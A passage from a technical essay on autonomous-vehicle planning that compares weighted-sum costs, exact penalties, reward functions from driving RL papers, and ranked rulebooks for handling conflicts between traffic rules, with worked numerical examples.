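The limit rules out the wide pass, and the close pass is quicker than waiting, so a planner with the constraint chooses the close pass. A weighted sum gives the same plan only if the close pass costs less than both alternatives. It costs less than waiting when $45 + 0.8w < 60$, or when the weight is below 18.75. It costs less than the wide pass when $45 + 0.8w < 5 + 2w$, or when the weight is above 33.3, so no weight meets both conditions. With a weight below 27.5, the vehicle takes the wide pass and breaks the limit by a metre. With a weight above 27.5, it waits, which takes 15 seconds longer than the close pass.

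A graph of delay against distance over the line shows why no weight selects the close pass. The straight line from waiting to the wide pass is at 38 seconds at 0.8 metres, and the close pass lies above it at 45 seconds. For any weight, one of the line's two ends has a lower weighted sum than a point above the line. If the close pass took less than 38 seconds, some weight would select it. The dual problem leads to the same conclusion, since its best bound is 32.5 seconds, at $\lambda = 27.5$, which is 12.5 seconds less than the constrained plan's delay.

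The close pass is still a sensible choice because it is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other trajectory improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. All Pareto-optimal trajectories together form the Pareto front. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) explains that a weighted sum can reach only those on the front's convex hull.

Ramirez and colleagues have a mathematical example in which the failure is complete. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. The cosine falls as $x$ grows, so the solution is the largest $x$ that the constraint allows, $\arcsin \epsilon$. The weighted sum is

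$$\cos x + c\,\sin x$$

This function is concave over the whole interval, so its minimum is at one of the ends. For $c$ below 1 it is at $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint, and for $c$ above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint at the highest possible cost. Using the correct Lagrange multiplier as the weight doesn't help. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.58, and with that weight the constrained solution maximizes the weighted sum.

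In many motion planning problems, a weighted sum cannot find every Pareto-optimal plan. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, planned paths past two obstacles, trading off length against clearance. The weighted sum found only a small part of the Pareto front, and tuning the weights more finely would not have found the rest. They attribute this to the robot's choice of which side to pass on. Closeness to the obstacle is then not a convex function of the path, because the average of a path on the left and one on the right goes through the obstacle. A car that can either stay behind a stopped vehicle or go round it faces a similar choice. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) gives an indoor example in which the path a user would prefer runs between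 the obstacles, and no weighted sum returns it.

Wilde and colleagues propose minimising the largest weighted cost instead of the sum, with a small extra term to break ties. On the blocked street, with delay at weight 1 and distance over the line at weight 50, waiting scores 60, the close pass 45 and the wide pass 100, so the vehicle chooses the close pass. Any distance weight between 22.5 and 75 gives the same result. The method can reach every Pareto-optimal trajectory, but searching a road graph with it is NP-hard, so computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the graph. The engineer must still find the right weight, since the 1 metre figure does not appear in the formula.

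### Penalising only the excess

The weighted sum charges the close pass for 0.8 metres that the rule allows. Suppose the planner charges only for the part beyond the limit, at $p$ seconds per metre:

$$C_0(\tau) + p\,\max\big(0,\ C_1(\tau) - 1\big)$$

The objective value, which the planner minimizes, is now 60 for waiting, 45 for the close pass and $5 + p$ for the wide pass. The vehicle passes closely for any $p$ above 40, so weights of 41 and 4 million give the same plan. This is an *exact penalty*, as is a penalty on slack when its weight is large enough.

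An exact penalty also needs less retuning when the scene changes. Beside the parked vans, any $p$ above 20 holds the vehicle to 1 metre. If a queue doubles the cost of delay, the threshold rises to 40, so a weight of 100 works in both cases. With the ordinary weighted sum, the engineer had to set the weight to exactly 20 in the first case and exactly 40 in the second.

For convex problems, the weight must exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier, according to a theorem used in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (Jerez, Goulart and colleagues, 2013). The designer would need the largest multiplier over every situation in which the system might have to plan. This is usually unknown, so in practice designers still have to tune the weight, but a much wider range of values will work. *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous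 Vehicles* (2023) describes a penalty of this type for keeping a car on the road.

Non-convex problems can need much larger weights. If a fourth trajectory in the blocked street went 1.01 metres over the line and had a delay of 40 seconds, the vehicle could save 5 seconds by exceeding the limit by a centimetre, and $p$ would have to be above 500 to prevent this.

Many planners penalise the square of the excess, which gives a smoother function but no longer produces exactly the same plan as the constraint. Beside the vans, a weight of 100 on the squared excess lets the vehicle go 1.095 metres over the line. A weight of 1,000 reduces this to 1.01 metres, but no weight brings it down to exactly 1 metre, because the squared penalty on a small enough excess is always outweighed by the time saved.

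*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* describes a planner from the lorry-software company Torc Robotics that accepts this drawback. It weights squared slack at 100 million for safety rules and 100,000 for traffic regulations, yet compliance with even the safety rules settles slightly below 100%. In 150 simulated scenes, the vehicle stayed on the drivable surface in 97.9% of time steps, compared with 100% for the recorded human drivers. The squared penalty is probably not the only reason, since the lapses were concentrated in scenes where the vehicle had strayed far from the human's route. The engineers chose squared penalties because their solver was markedly more reliable with them over about 28,000 planning cycles. Jerez and colleagues use both a linear term, which makes the penalty exact if its weight is large enough, and a squared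 term, which keeps the arithmetic stable.

A violation measure is zero whenever a trajectory keeps the rule, so a penalty on it applies only to the excess. Under a rule never to cross the solid line, every metre over the line is excess, and any weight above 27.5 makes the vehicle wait, just as the constraint would. Weights cause trouble when a planner penalises a quantity that the rule partly allows, such as speed or distance from the centre of the lane. Ramirez and colleagues therefore criticise fixed weights on the quantity itself, in formulas that state no limit, but exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise violations.

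### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez and colleagues write about deep learning in general, and their argument applies most directly to policies that developers train in advance. They hold that fixed weights are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They give two reasons besides the cosine counterexample.

Finding the right weight can take many training runs. In one experiment, a network for recognising handwritten digits had to work with at most half of its connections active, give or take one percentage point. The researchers penalised the share of active connections and searched for the weight by repeatedly halving the interval on a logarithmic scale. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. Five more runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%. Meeting this one requirement took seven runs, and with several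 requirements the weights also affect one another.

In another experiment, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. The researchers tried 20 fixed penalty weights between 0 and 100. A weight of 1 gave an average of 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. A method that adjusts the weight during training met the target with 84% accuracy, and it worked for 15 of the 20 settings of its own tuning parameter. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable fixed weight.

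Their other reason is accountability. A constraint sets a level, and anyone can check whether the trained model meets it. Relaxing the requirement means changing that level, which people can see and dispute. With a fixed weight, an engineer can relax the requirement by lowering a coefficient, and the change looks like routine tuning. If a manufacturer tells a regulator that its cars go at most 1 metre over the line, the regulator can check. A claim that each metre over the line carries a 30-second penalty is much harder to check, and the regulator can't tell from it how far over the line the cars will go.

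Ramirez and colleagues also discuss five objections to their view:

- A penalty may describe the problem better when the quantity is a preference with no clear threshold. They agree. Passenger comfort would be an example in driving.
- Fixed weights are convenient, because standard training software minimises a single number. They reply that adjusting the weights during training needs little extra machinery, and in their tests it added 5% or less to the running time.
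- Fixed weights often work well enough. They answer that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement.
- Constrained problems can be hard to solve. Training may oscillate or diverge, and even on the cosine example the basic multiplier method fails unless the designer adds damping. They reply that the weighted problem is just as irregular, and that the difficulty only moves into choosing the weight.
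- A model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data. They accept this, but point out that a penalty has the same weakness.

The experiments are small (the classifier learned from 400 points), so they illustrate the tuning problem but don't show how serious it is for a driving policy. The accountability argument doesn't depend on them and seems the strongest for traffic rules. A regulator could address the accountability concern by setting the required level itself, for instance with a test that every car must pass, and letting the manufacturer use any formula. A manufacturer that used fixed weights would then have to retrain until the car passed.

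### Weights as exchange rates

When a reward function has several terms, their weights set an exchange rate between every pair, even if the designer never considered it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives full details of the reward functions in ten papers on reinforcement learning for driving, and some of the implied rates are startling.

CIRL, a 2018 system by Liang and colleagues, subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 points for every tenth of a second that the car overlaps the oncoming lane. At 60 km/h the car gains 60 points every tenth of a second, so a sixth of a second of driving offsets the pedestrian penalty. But a collision also ends the drive, and the reward that the car then misses is usually a larger deterrent than the penalty.

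In the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the car earns 1 point per metre of progress. It loses 2 points when it moves fully into the other lane, which cancels the reward for 2 metres of driving. But the penalty depends on the change in overlap with the other lane, so the car gets the 2 points back when it returns. A car that drove the whole route on the wrong side and moved back just before the end would have no net penalty.

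A 2020 reward function by Wang and colleagues deducts 50 points for a collision, the same as for running out of time and five times as much as for running a red light. These designers probably would not have defended such ratios, which were a by-product of trying to get a policy to learn.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms need no weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure that agencies use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. Obeying the law was harder to price because the penalties for an offence include fines, time lost to police and courts, and perhaps prison, with no obvious way to convert between them. These penalties also leave out the cost to other people. Even with a complete price list, the planner could still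 choose to break the law whenever the benefit exceeded the price.

### Nineteen reward functions and eight checks

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, nearly all from 2017 to 2020, and examined ten of them closely, so their results describe research prototypes of that period. Their lasting contribution is eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function, most of them before training. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw in the reward function, while failing any of the others suggests there may be one.

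| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of the 19 did |
| Does it rank trajectories as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept more risk than people would? | the other 2 of the 9 did |
| Does it have loopholes that a policy can learn? | a racing car kept to the middle of the track because the reward favoured it |
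| Is something missing? | for example, passenger comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | for example, a collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | all 8 teams that described their process had |
| Is the published description incomplete? | in 9 of the 10 |

Rewarding a way of driving is called *reward shaping*. Designers use it because a reward that arrives only at the destination gives a learner little guidance. Typical examples are penalties for changing lanes or for leaving the centre of the lane. Such penalties can backfire, since a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Whether a term is shaping can depend on the law. Knox and colleagues considered one paper's reward for keeping to the right-hand lane a doubtful case because some US states require this.

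Seven reward functions gave a higher score to a car that drives half of its route and then crashes than to one that stays parked, because the reward for half a drive exceeded the collision penalty. Completing the drive earns even more, so a policy trained on such a function doesn't seek a crash, but it chooses setting off over staying parked even if that crash is certain.

For the two remaining functions, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk the car would accept. Let $G$ be the total reward of a trajectory and $p$ the probability of arriving safely. The reward function is indifferent between staying parked and setting off when

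$$G_{idle} = p\,G_{success} + (1-p)\,G_{crash}$$

One of the two functions comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. The car loses 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 points for a collision and gains 1 point for getting across. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and scores $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. A crash halfway scores $-0.1 - 10 = -10.1$. Standing still until the time limit of 20 seconds scores $-1$. Solving for $p$ gives

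$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = 0.835$$

Under this reward function, driving is therefore the better choice as long as the car crashes less than about once for every five successful crossings. Each crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so the threshold is one collision every 0.11 km. The other function's threshold was stricter, at about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is still 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

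By that comparison, the drunk teenagers have a collision roughly every 2,000 km. For Isele and colleagues' function to require even this level of safety, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10.

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low. A policy that has just started learning crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a very large penalty, it scores best by not moving. *DriveMind* (2025) reports this from training runs with older reward functions. One learning method ended up at close to zero speed when its only signal was a penalty for collisions, and a reward dominated by large safety penalties often produced overly cautious driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The penalty would then help the car learn at first and later reflect how bad a collision is, whereas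 a single fixed weight has to do both at once.

### What later reviews found

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same problems in a later set of papers. Most still added the reward terms together, many without weights, so that safety counted more than progress only when its term was larger. Designers who used weights had usually tuned them by hand. No paper strictly enforced speed limits. Those that dealt with speeding reduced the reward in proportion to the excess, and none adapted its reward function to the driving context.

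Abouelazm and colleagues also describe a case much like the blocked street. If a stationary obstacle blocks the way and the car is penalized for every second it waits, the total eventually exceeds the penalty for a collision, and the car may score higher by driving into the obstacle. Isele and colleagues' function deducts 0.05 points per second of waiting, so waiting 200 seconds is penalized as much as a crash, and waiting an hour behind the broken-down car as much as 18 crashes. Their training runs lasted at most 60 seconds, so this problem could not have appeared in them.

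Abouelazm and colleagues consider driving too complex for the eight checks to be practical by hand, particularly the search for loopholes, and call for automatic tests that generate critical situations. But comparing a function's scores for a crash and a parked car takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and would have exposed the flaw in seven of the nine functions.

Weighted sums are still the usual choice, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which warns that adding terms makes tuning harder and can give the learner conflicting signals. Some researchers now use language models to write the reward function, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) objects that these functions still reduce all the terms to one number, so the underlying difficulty remains.

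*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a hand-designed reward that adds up a reward for progress, a reward for speed, a penalty for distance from the centre of the lane, and a final bonus for arriving or penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The paper describes the sum as balancing progress, safety and rule compliance, but none of the terms refers to a traffic light or a posted speed limit. The speed reward grows with speed, measured against a maximum of 80 km/h. The lane penalty applies at any distance from the centre, although a car may lawfully drive anywhere between the lines.

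## Ranking rules for cases where not all can be kept

A designer can state which rules matter more than which others without assigning a numerical penalty to every breach. Censi and colleagues wrote their rulebooks this way for nuTonomy's cars. No amount of saved time can then justify breaking a rule that ranks above speed.

### The order on rules and the order on outcomes

A rulebook compares outcomes, which record what everyone in the scene does, because whether the vehicle hits a pedestrian also depends on the pedestrian. Each rule measures how much an outcome violates it, and the designer sets a priority order on the rules. One rule may rank above another, the two may rank equally, or the designer may leave them unranked relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each: avoiding collisions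 ranks above using turn signals, staying on the drivable area ranks equally with respecting the lane direction, and the safety of property and the safety of animals are unranked.

The order on rules produces an order on outcomes. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if every rule that $x$ breaks more seriously is outweighed by a higher rule that $x$ breaks less seriously:

$$x \precsim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y) \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

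If this holds from $x$ to $y$ but not from $y$ to $x$, then $x$ is strictly better. If it holds in neither direction, the two outcomes are incomparable. When the designer has ranked every pair of rules, the result is the lexicographic order, in which outcomes are compared on the most important rule first and lower rules are used only to break ties.

Censi and colleagues prove that these preferences can't form a cycle, such as $x$ better than $y$, $y$ better than $z$ and $z$ better than $x$. A planner with a finite list of candidates can therefore always find at least one that no other candidate beats. This holds even if every candidate ends in a crash, because the definition excludes no outcome as infeasible.

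### Four ways round an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a vehicle that meets an obstacle in its lane. The vehicle has room to squeeze past within the lane, unlike in the blocked-street example. They compare four trajectories on four rules. For simplicity, they score the first three rules as 0 (kept) or 1 (broken).

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
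|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$: straight on, into the obstacle's place | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| $b$: past the obstacle, within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| $c$: over the lane boundary, with enough room | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| $d$: over the boundary, on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and nobody has ranked them against each other.

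Trajectory $b$ beats $a$ because it is better on blockage, which ranks above path length, the only rule on which $b$ is worse. Trajectories $c$ and $d$ are also worse than $a$ on lane keeping, but blockage outranks that too, so both beat $a$. Trajectories $c$ and $d$ differ only in path length, and $c$ beats $d$ on that rule.

Neither $b$ nor $c$ ranks above the other. They tie on blockage, the only rule ranked above clearance or lane keeping, and $b$ is worse on clearance while $c$ is worse on lane keeping. For the same reason, $b$ and $d$ are incomparable. The partial ranking still rules out $a$ and $d$, leaving a choice between $b$ and $c$.

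Ranking the middle two rules settles that choice. The order from best to worst is $b, c, d, a$ if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and $c, d, b, a$ if clearance ranks above lane keeping. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings in a planning experiment for a Renault Zoe, measuring clearance by how far the gap fell short of a minimum. The car stayed in its lane but passed too close to a stationary vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, and it crossed the lane boundary and left enough room when clearance ranked higher.

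### Extending a rulebook without reversing it

A government that publishes a rulebook will want manufacturers to add detail without overturning its preferences. Censi and colleagues allow three operations on a rulebook and prove that if one outcome was strictly better than another before these changes, it still is afterwards.

- Adding a priority between two unranked rules is safe because every higher rule that outweighed a breach is still higher.
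- Merging two rules of equal rank replaces them with a single measure that grows whenever either of them grows, such as $2r_1 + r_2$. An outcome that is worse on the merged rule was worse on at least one of the originals, so a rule above both must already have outweighed the difference.
- Adding a new rule below all the others is safe because a strictly better outcome is already better on some older rule, which outranks the new one. Outcomes that used to tie may now differ.

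Merging reintroduces weights, but only between rules of the same rank. In another of their experiments, the car had to move into the left lane before a left turn, and a stationary vehicle delayed the manoeuvre. The merged cost was the penalty for changing lanes too near the intersection plus $c_\tau$ times the amount of turning. The path depended on $c_\tau$, but no value of $c_\tau$ could affect the higher-ranked blockage rule.

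Adding a rule anywhere except the bottom of the ranking can reverse earlier preferences. Suppose lane keeping ranks above clearance, so $b$ is best. A city then adds a rule against driving within reach of a parked car's doors, which only $b$ breaks. If the new rule ranks above lane keeping, $c$ becomes best. If the city leaves the two rules unranked against each other, $b$ and $c$ become incomparable, and merging the rules later could favour either.

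The obstacle example shows how a national rulebook could grow in layers:

| Author | Addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National regulator | blockage above lane keeping and clearance | $b$, $c$ and $d$ beat $a$; $c$ and $d$ tie |
| Region | clearance above lane keeping | $c$ and $d$ beat $b$ |
| Manufacturer | path length at the bottom | $c$ beats $d$ |

Another region could put lane keeping first, and its cars would choose $b$. Both regions would respect the national preference against $a$.

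The layers have to be added in order of priority, though, with the highest first. Censi and colleagues give the side of the road to drive on as an example of a regional rule, and this rule must rank far above path length. If the national rulebook already contained path length or comfort, a region could add its rule at the bottom, where it would be nearly useless, or higher up, where the guarantee no longer applies. So a national rulebook should probably either leave out low-priority matters or contain a general rule about driving on the correct side of the road and let each region specify the side.

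### Who should set the order

Censi and colleagues put human safety first and consider every other priority among their groups of rules open to debate. Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, which describes their later work, suggests that the law would put "avoid harming humans or property" first, and each company could decide whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb. After a crash, a court could ask whether the vehicle had followed the priorities that the law put first.

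Some of the authority and material needed to rank traffic rules already exists. Raviv concludes in *Rules of the Road* that US federal regulators can issue safety standards for autonomous vehicles under current law, although the standards he proposes rely on safety cases, performance requirements and simulation. The British Highway Code distinguishes what drivers "must" do from what they "should" do, which amounts to a coarse ranking. The software in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) gives a vehicle the Highway Code rules that apply. If two "should" rules conflict, the vehicle may obey either or neither.

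A regulator can't realistically rank every pair of rules. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) collect 19 driving rules and note that these have more than $10^{35}$ possible orders. They therefore sort the rules into seven groups, such as "safety-critical", "road compliance" and "passenger comfort", and rank the groups. Censi and colleagues similarly expected to need about a dozen groups for their estimated 200 rules.

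One order may not suit every situation. Chang and colleagues would let an ambulance on duty put progress above road compliance, and would rank rules about keeping extra distance higher for a car with weak brakes. A regulator would then have to specify which order applies when. If an engineer defined a condition such as "dense traffic" too broadly, the car could do a lot of damage by using that condition's order in situations it wasn't meant for.

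### Ranking collisions by fault

The most contentious priority in Censi and colleagues' paper concerns blame. In their experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and approach at 1 m/s. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it would need 12.9 metres to stop and will hit one of them.

When the planner ranks collisions only by the car's speed on impact, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. When the planner puts avoiding at-fault collisions first, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving against the traffic, at a higher speed but without being at fault. By these figures, braking in a straight line leads to an impact at about 4.1 m/s, compared with about 3.4 m/s if swerving gave the car one more metre to brake.

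The objection to ranking fault first is that people's injuries don't depend on who is liable, and that a manufacturer has an obvious financial interest in this order. Wongpiromsarn mentions a crash in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. If the law would blame the swerving car for hitting the oncoming car but not for hitting the person, a planner that ranks fault first would keep the car in its lane and hit the person, even at a speed that would kill a pedestrian but only dent a car.

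One defence of the ranking is that swerving moves the harm from someone who broke the rules to someone in the opposite lane who kept them. *SUBMISSION TO NTC*, an individual's proposal to Australia's National Transport Commission, also argues for deciding by people's roles, including who is at fault, on the grounds that a car can know these for certain during an accident. That seems optimistic about fault, which courts may take months to establish.

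The position of the other rules matters as well. In Censi and colleagues' diagram for this case, the order is "no collisions at fault", then "no crossing double lines", then "no collisions". If an obstacle appears in the car's lane through no fault of the car's and the opposite lane is empty, the car hits the obstacle, because avoiding a collision that isn't its fault ranks below staying on its side of the double line. Censi and colleagues present the example as capturing Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but that model would require the car to swerve here. Moving the double-line rule to the bottom fixes this without changing their intended result. Their examples are deliberately simplified, and the slip shows how easily a short, readable ranking can have an unintended consequence.

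A compromise is to merge the two kinds of collision into one rank and multiply the impact speed by $k$ when the car is at fault. If the car would cause an impact at 3.4 m/s by swerving, and would otherwise be in an impact at 4.1 m/s that is not its fault, it swerves when $k$ is below about 1.2. The public could then debate the size of $k$. This is again a weight, but it compares two kinds of harm rather than harm and delay.

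### Trivial breaches of important rules

Under a strict ranking, the smallest breach of a high rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. The rule catalogue in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* shows how this could go wrong. Its top level contains both hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and passing a cyclist too closely. The required gap is $(1.5 + 0.05v) \times 1.25$ metres, where $v$ is presumably the speed in m/s, so even a car at a crawl must leave almost 1.9 metres. A rule against standing nearly still is eight levels lower. If a cyclist has stopped beside a narrow street that leaves a gap of only 1.8 metres, a strict ranking would keep the car waiting for as long as the cyclist stands there. (Torc's planner uses large weights instead of a strict ranking, so it might pass.)

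Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because almost every trajectory carries some risk of a collision. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is driving at 15 m/s towards a group of people on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. Somebody might step into the road, which is more likely if the car slows down and seems to be giving way. The violation measure for a collision is the square of the impact speed.

| Plan | Chance that someone steps out | Measure if so | Expected value | Lane departure |
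|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going, 1 metre further out | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1 m |

Collisions rank first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort last. If the planner minimises the expected value of each measure in that order, only the last two plans remain after the collision rule is applied, and the lane-keeping rule then excludes the one that leaves the lane. The car therefore brakes hard to a standstill whenever people are walking along the pavement.

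Wongpiromsarn's remedy is to give each rule a tolerance $\gamma$ and count only the risk above it:

$$r_{risk}(\tau) = \max\big(0,\ \rho(\tau) - \gamma\big)$$

Here $\rho(\tau)$ is the risk of trajectory $\tau$ under that rule. It can be the expected violation, the worst case, or an average over the worst few per cent of cases, and can differ between rules. All trajectories within the tolerance count as equally good, so lower-ranked rules are used to choose among them. The car moves out and keeps going if the lane rule tolerates a departure of 1 metre, but keeps going in its lane if the collision rule tolerates an expected value of 0.3. These probabilities are invented. A fleet that accepted a risk of 0.1% and passed a thousand such groups a day would hit someone about once a day, so a realistic tolerance would have to be far smaller.

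A tolerance shifts the threshold at which a higher-ranked rule overrides all lower ones, but doesn't remove it. With a tolerance of 0.3, a risk of 0.301 still outweighs any number of breaches of lower-ranked rules. Sorting violations into coarse bands, as Halder and colleagues do, has the same limitation at the edge of each band. But a tolerance, like a limit, is in the rule's own units, so a regulator can discuss it more easily than a weight. For rules that should trade off gradually, giving them equal rank and merging their measures seems better than any tolerance.

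### Pairs that nobody has ranked

Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that a partial order doesn't give a car well-defined behaviour. If two cars with the same rulebook met the same obstacle, one could choose $b$ and the other $c$. That makes the cars harder for other road users to predict.

Censi and colleagues left the gaps on purpose, following the maxim that "good specifications specify little", and expected each developer to fill them until every pair of rules was ranked. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, relies on a proof that the gaps can always be filled without contradicting the original order. A trajectory that is best under the completed order is also unbeaten under the partial one. In the obstacle example, the two unbeaten trajectories, $b$ and $c$, are each best under one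 of the two completed orders. The developer is therefore choosing only among outcomes that the regulator has declined to rank. Wongpiromsarn also shows that if an alternative does better than an unbeaten trajectory on one rule, it must do worse on another rule that isn't lower in priority. A manufacturer can cite that other rule to explain why the car didn't take the alternative.

Other work uses a format that prevents gaps in the ranking. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) groups equally important rules into classes and ranks the classes, so any two rules are either equally important or one ranks above the other. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2023), some of them at the self-driving company Motional, call this structure TORQ, for "total order over equivalence classes".

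Phan-Minh and colleagues ask when a partial order of rules is enough to rank every set of rules that a car might satisfy. They treat each rule as either kept or broken, and call an order *consistent* if there is exactly one impartial way to extend it. Impartial means, roughly, that two rules may get different levels only if there is a reason for it in the given order. A sufficient condition is that every chain of priorities from top to bottom has the same length. Suppose safety ranks above lawfulness, lawfulness ranks above comfort, and courtesy is ranked only below safety. This order fails because one chain has three rules and the other has two, so courtesy could go on the level of lawfulness or of comfort, with no basis for choosing between them. Ranking courtesy above comfort makes the order consistent. The car then counts the rules it can keep on each level, starting from the top.

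This gives a definite answer by treating lawfulness and courtesy as equal, although nobody decided that they were. A regulator may have left the pair unranked because the public disagreed, which is different from judging them equal, but the method treats both cases the same way. An order is more *complete*, in their sense, if it covers more of what matters, and a designer may add rules as long as the chains stay equal in length.

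They also propose a short ranking that a government could impose on all manufacturers, with safety first, avoiding deadlock second and lawfulness third. On the blocked street in Maryland, a car using this ranking would cross the solid line as soon as it could safely.

Even a full ranking of the rules doesn't always determine what a car should do when its best choice depends on what another car does. In an example from Phan-Minh and colleagues, debris blocks a car's lane while another car approaches. The blocked car does best to pass if the oncoming car keeps its speed, and to wait if the oncoming car speeds up. Both of these outcomes are stable, since neither car gains by changing its own choice alone, but the cars crash if one passes while the other speeds up. The researchers suggest that the cars communicate or follow a shared convention, and that both take the cautious option if they can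 do neither.

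## Computing a plan under ranked rules

A planner can use a ranking of rules to decide which of two trajectories is better, but it has to find the best of infinitely many, several times a second. Trying every combination of rules that the vehicle might obey, starting with the full set, would mean checking up to 4,096 combinations for 12 rules. Researchers have found several ways to shorten this search, two of which turn the ranking back into a single number.

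### Searching a graph

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) represents the road as a graph. Its nodes are regions, such as a stretch of one lane, and its edges are the moves a vehicle can make between them. Each rule is a formula in linear temporal logic with its own reward, which a path earns by satisfying the formula. The planner looks for the path with the largest total reward. It runs one search on a larger graph, in which every node combines a place on the road with the state of an automaton that tracks the rules, instead of searching separately for a path that satisfies each subset of rules.

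Adding up rewards for following rules does not guarantee that a higher-ranked rule takes priority over lower-ranked ones. Suppose avoiding a collision is worth 3, and staying in the lane and driving in the right direction are worth 2 each. A path that hits something but follows the other two rules scores 4, while a path that avoids the collision but breaks both scores only 3. Rewards of 4, 2 and 1 prevent this because each is larger than the sum of the lower ones. The rewards are also all-or-nothing, so a path that crosses the lane line for a second loses as much as one that never returns to the lane.

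Reyes Castro and colleagues, largely the same team, dealt with both problems in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*. Each path has a list of numbers, one for each priority level, and the planner compares the lists lexicographically. A lasting breach is measured by how much time would have to be cut from the trajectory for the rest to comply, and a line crossing counts once. If two routes reach the same node and one has the better list, it stays better when both are extended in the same way, so the planner can discard the other. As Halder and colleagues point out, this works only for measures that add up along the path, which excludes robustness because it can depend on a single worst moment.

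The algorithm builds its graph one point at a time. It draws a random position and heading, connects that point to nearby ones by the quickest curves the car can drive, discards curves that hit an obstacle, and checks whether the new point gives its neighbours a better route. The researchers prove that the result converges to the best trajectory as the number of points grows, though it may still be some way off at any finite time. In one simulation, the score listed violations of the pavement rule, the solid-line rule, and a third level for driving in the wrong direction and crossing dotted lines. An early plan crossed the solid line twice and scored (0, 2, 48.1). With minutes more computing, the planner found a route that crossed it once and scored (0, 1, 25.17).

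The third level still used weights. Crossing a dotted line counted the same as ten time units of driving in the wrong direction, so that the car would stay across the line between two nearby obstacles instead of weaving back and forth. The researchers also ran the algorithm on a golf cart in Singapore, which overtook a stalled car at about 10 km/h.

In this method, reaching the destination acts as a hard constraint that comes before every rule, even though it isn't in the ranking. The simulated car also drives at a constant speed, so it can't wait. On the blocked street, it would therefore cross the solid line no matter how high the rule against crossing it ranked.

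### Optimising one rule at a time

A more direct method, known as the *preemptive* scheme, solves one optimisation problem per rule. The planner first finds the smallest possible violation of the top rule. It then minimises the violation of the next rule among trajectories that do equally well on the top one, and so on down the list. If $C_j^*$ is the best value found for rule $j$, the problem for rule $i$ is

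$$\text{minimise } C_i(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_j(\tau) = C_j^* \ \text{ for every } j < i$$

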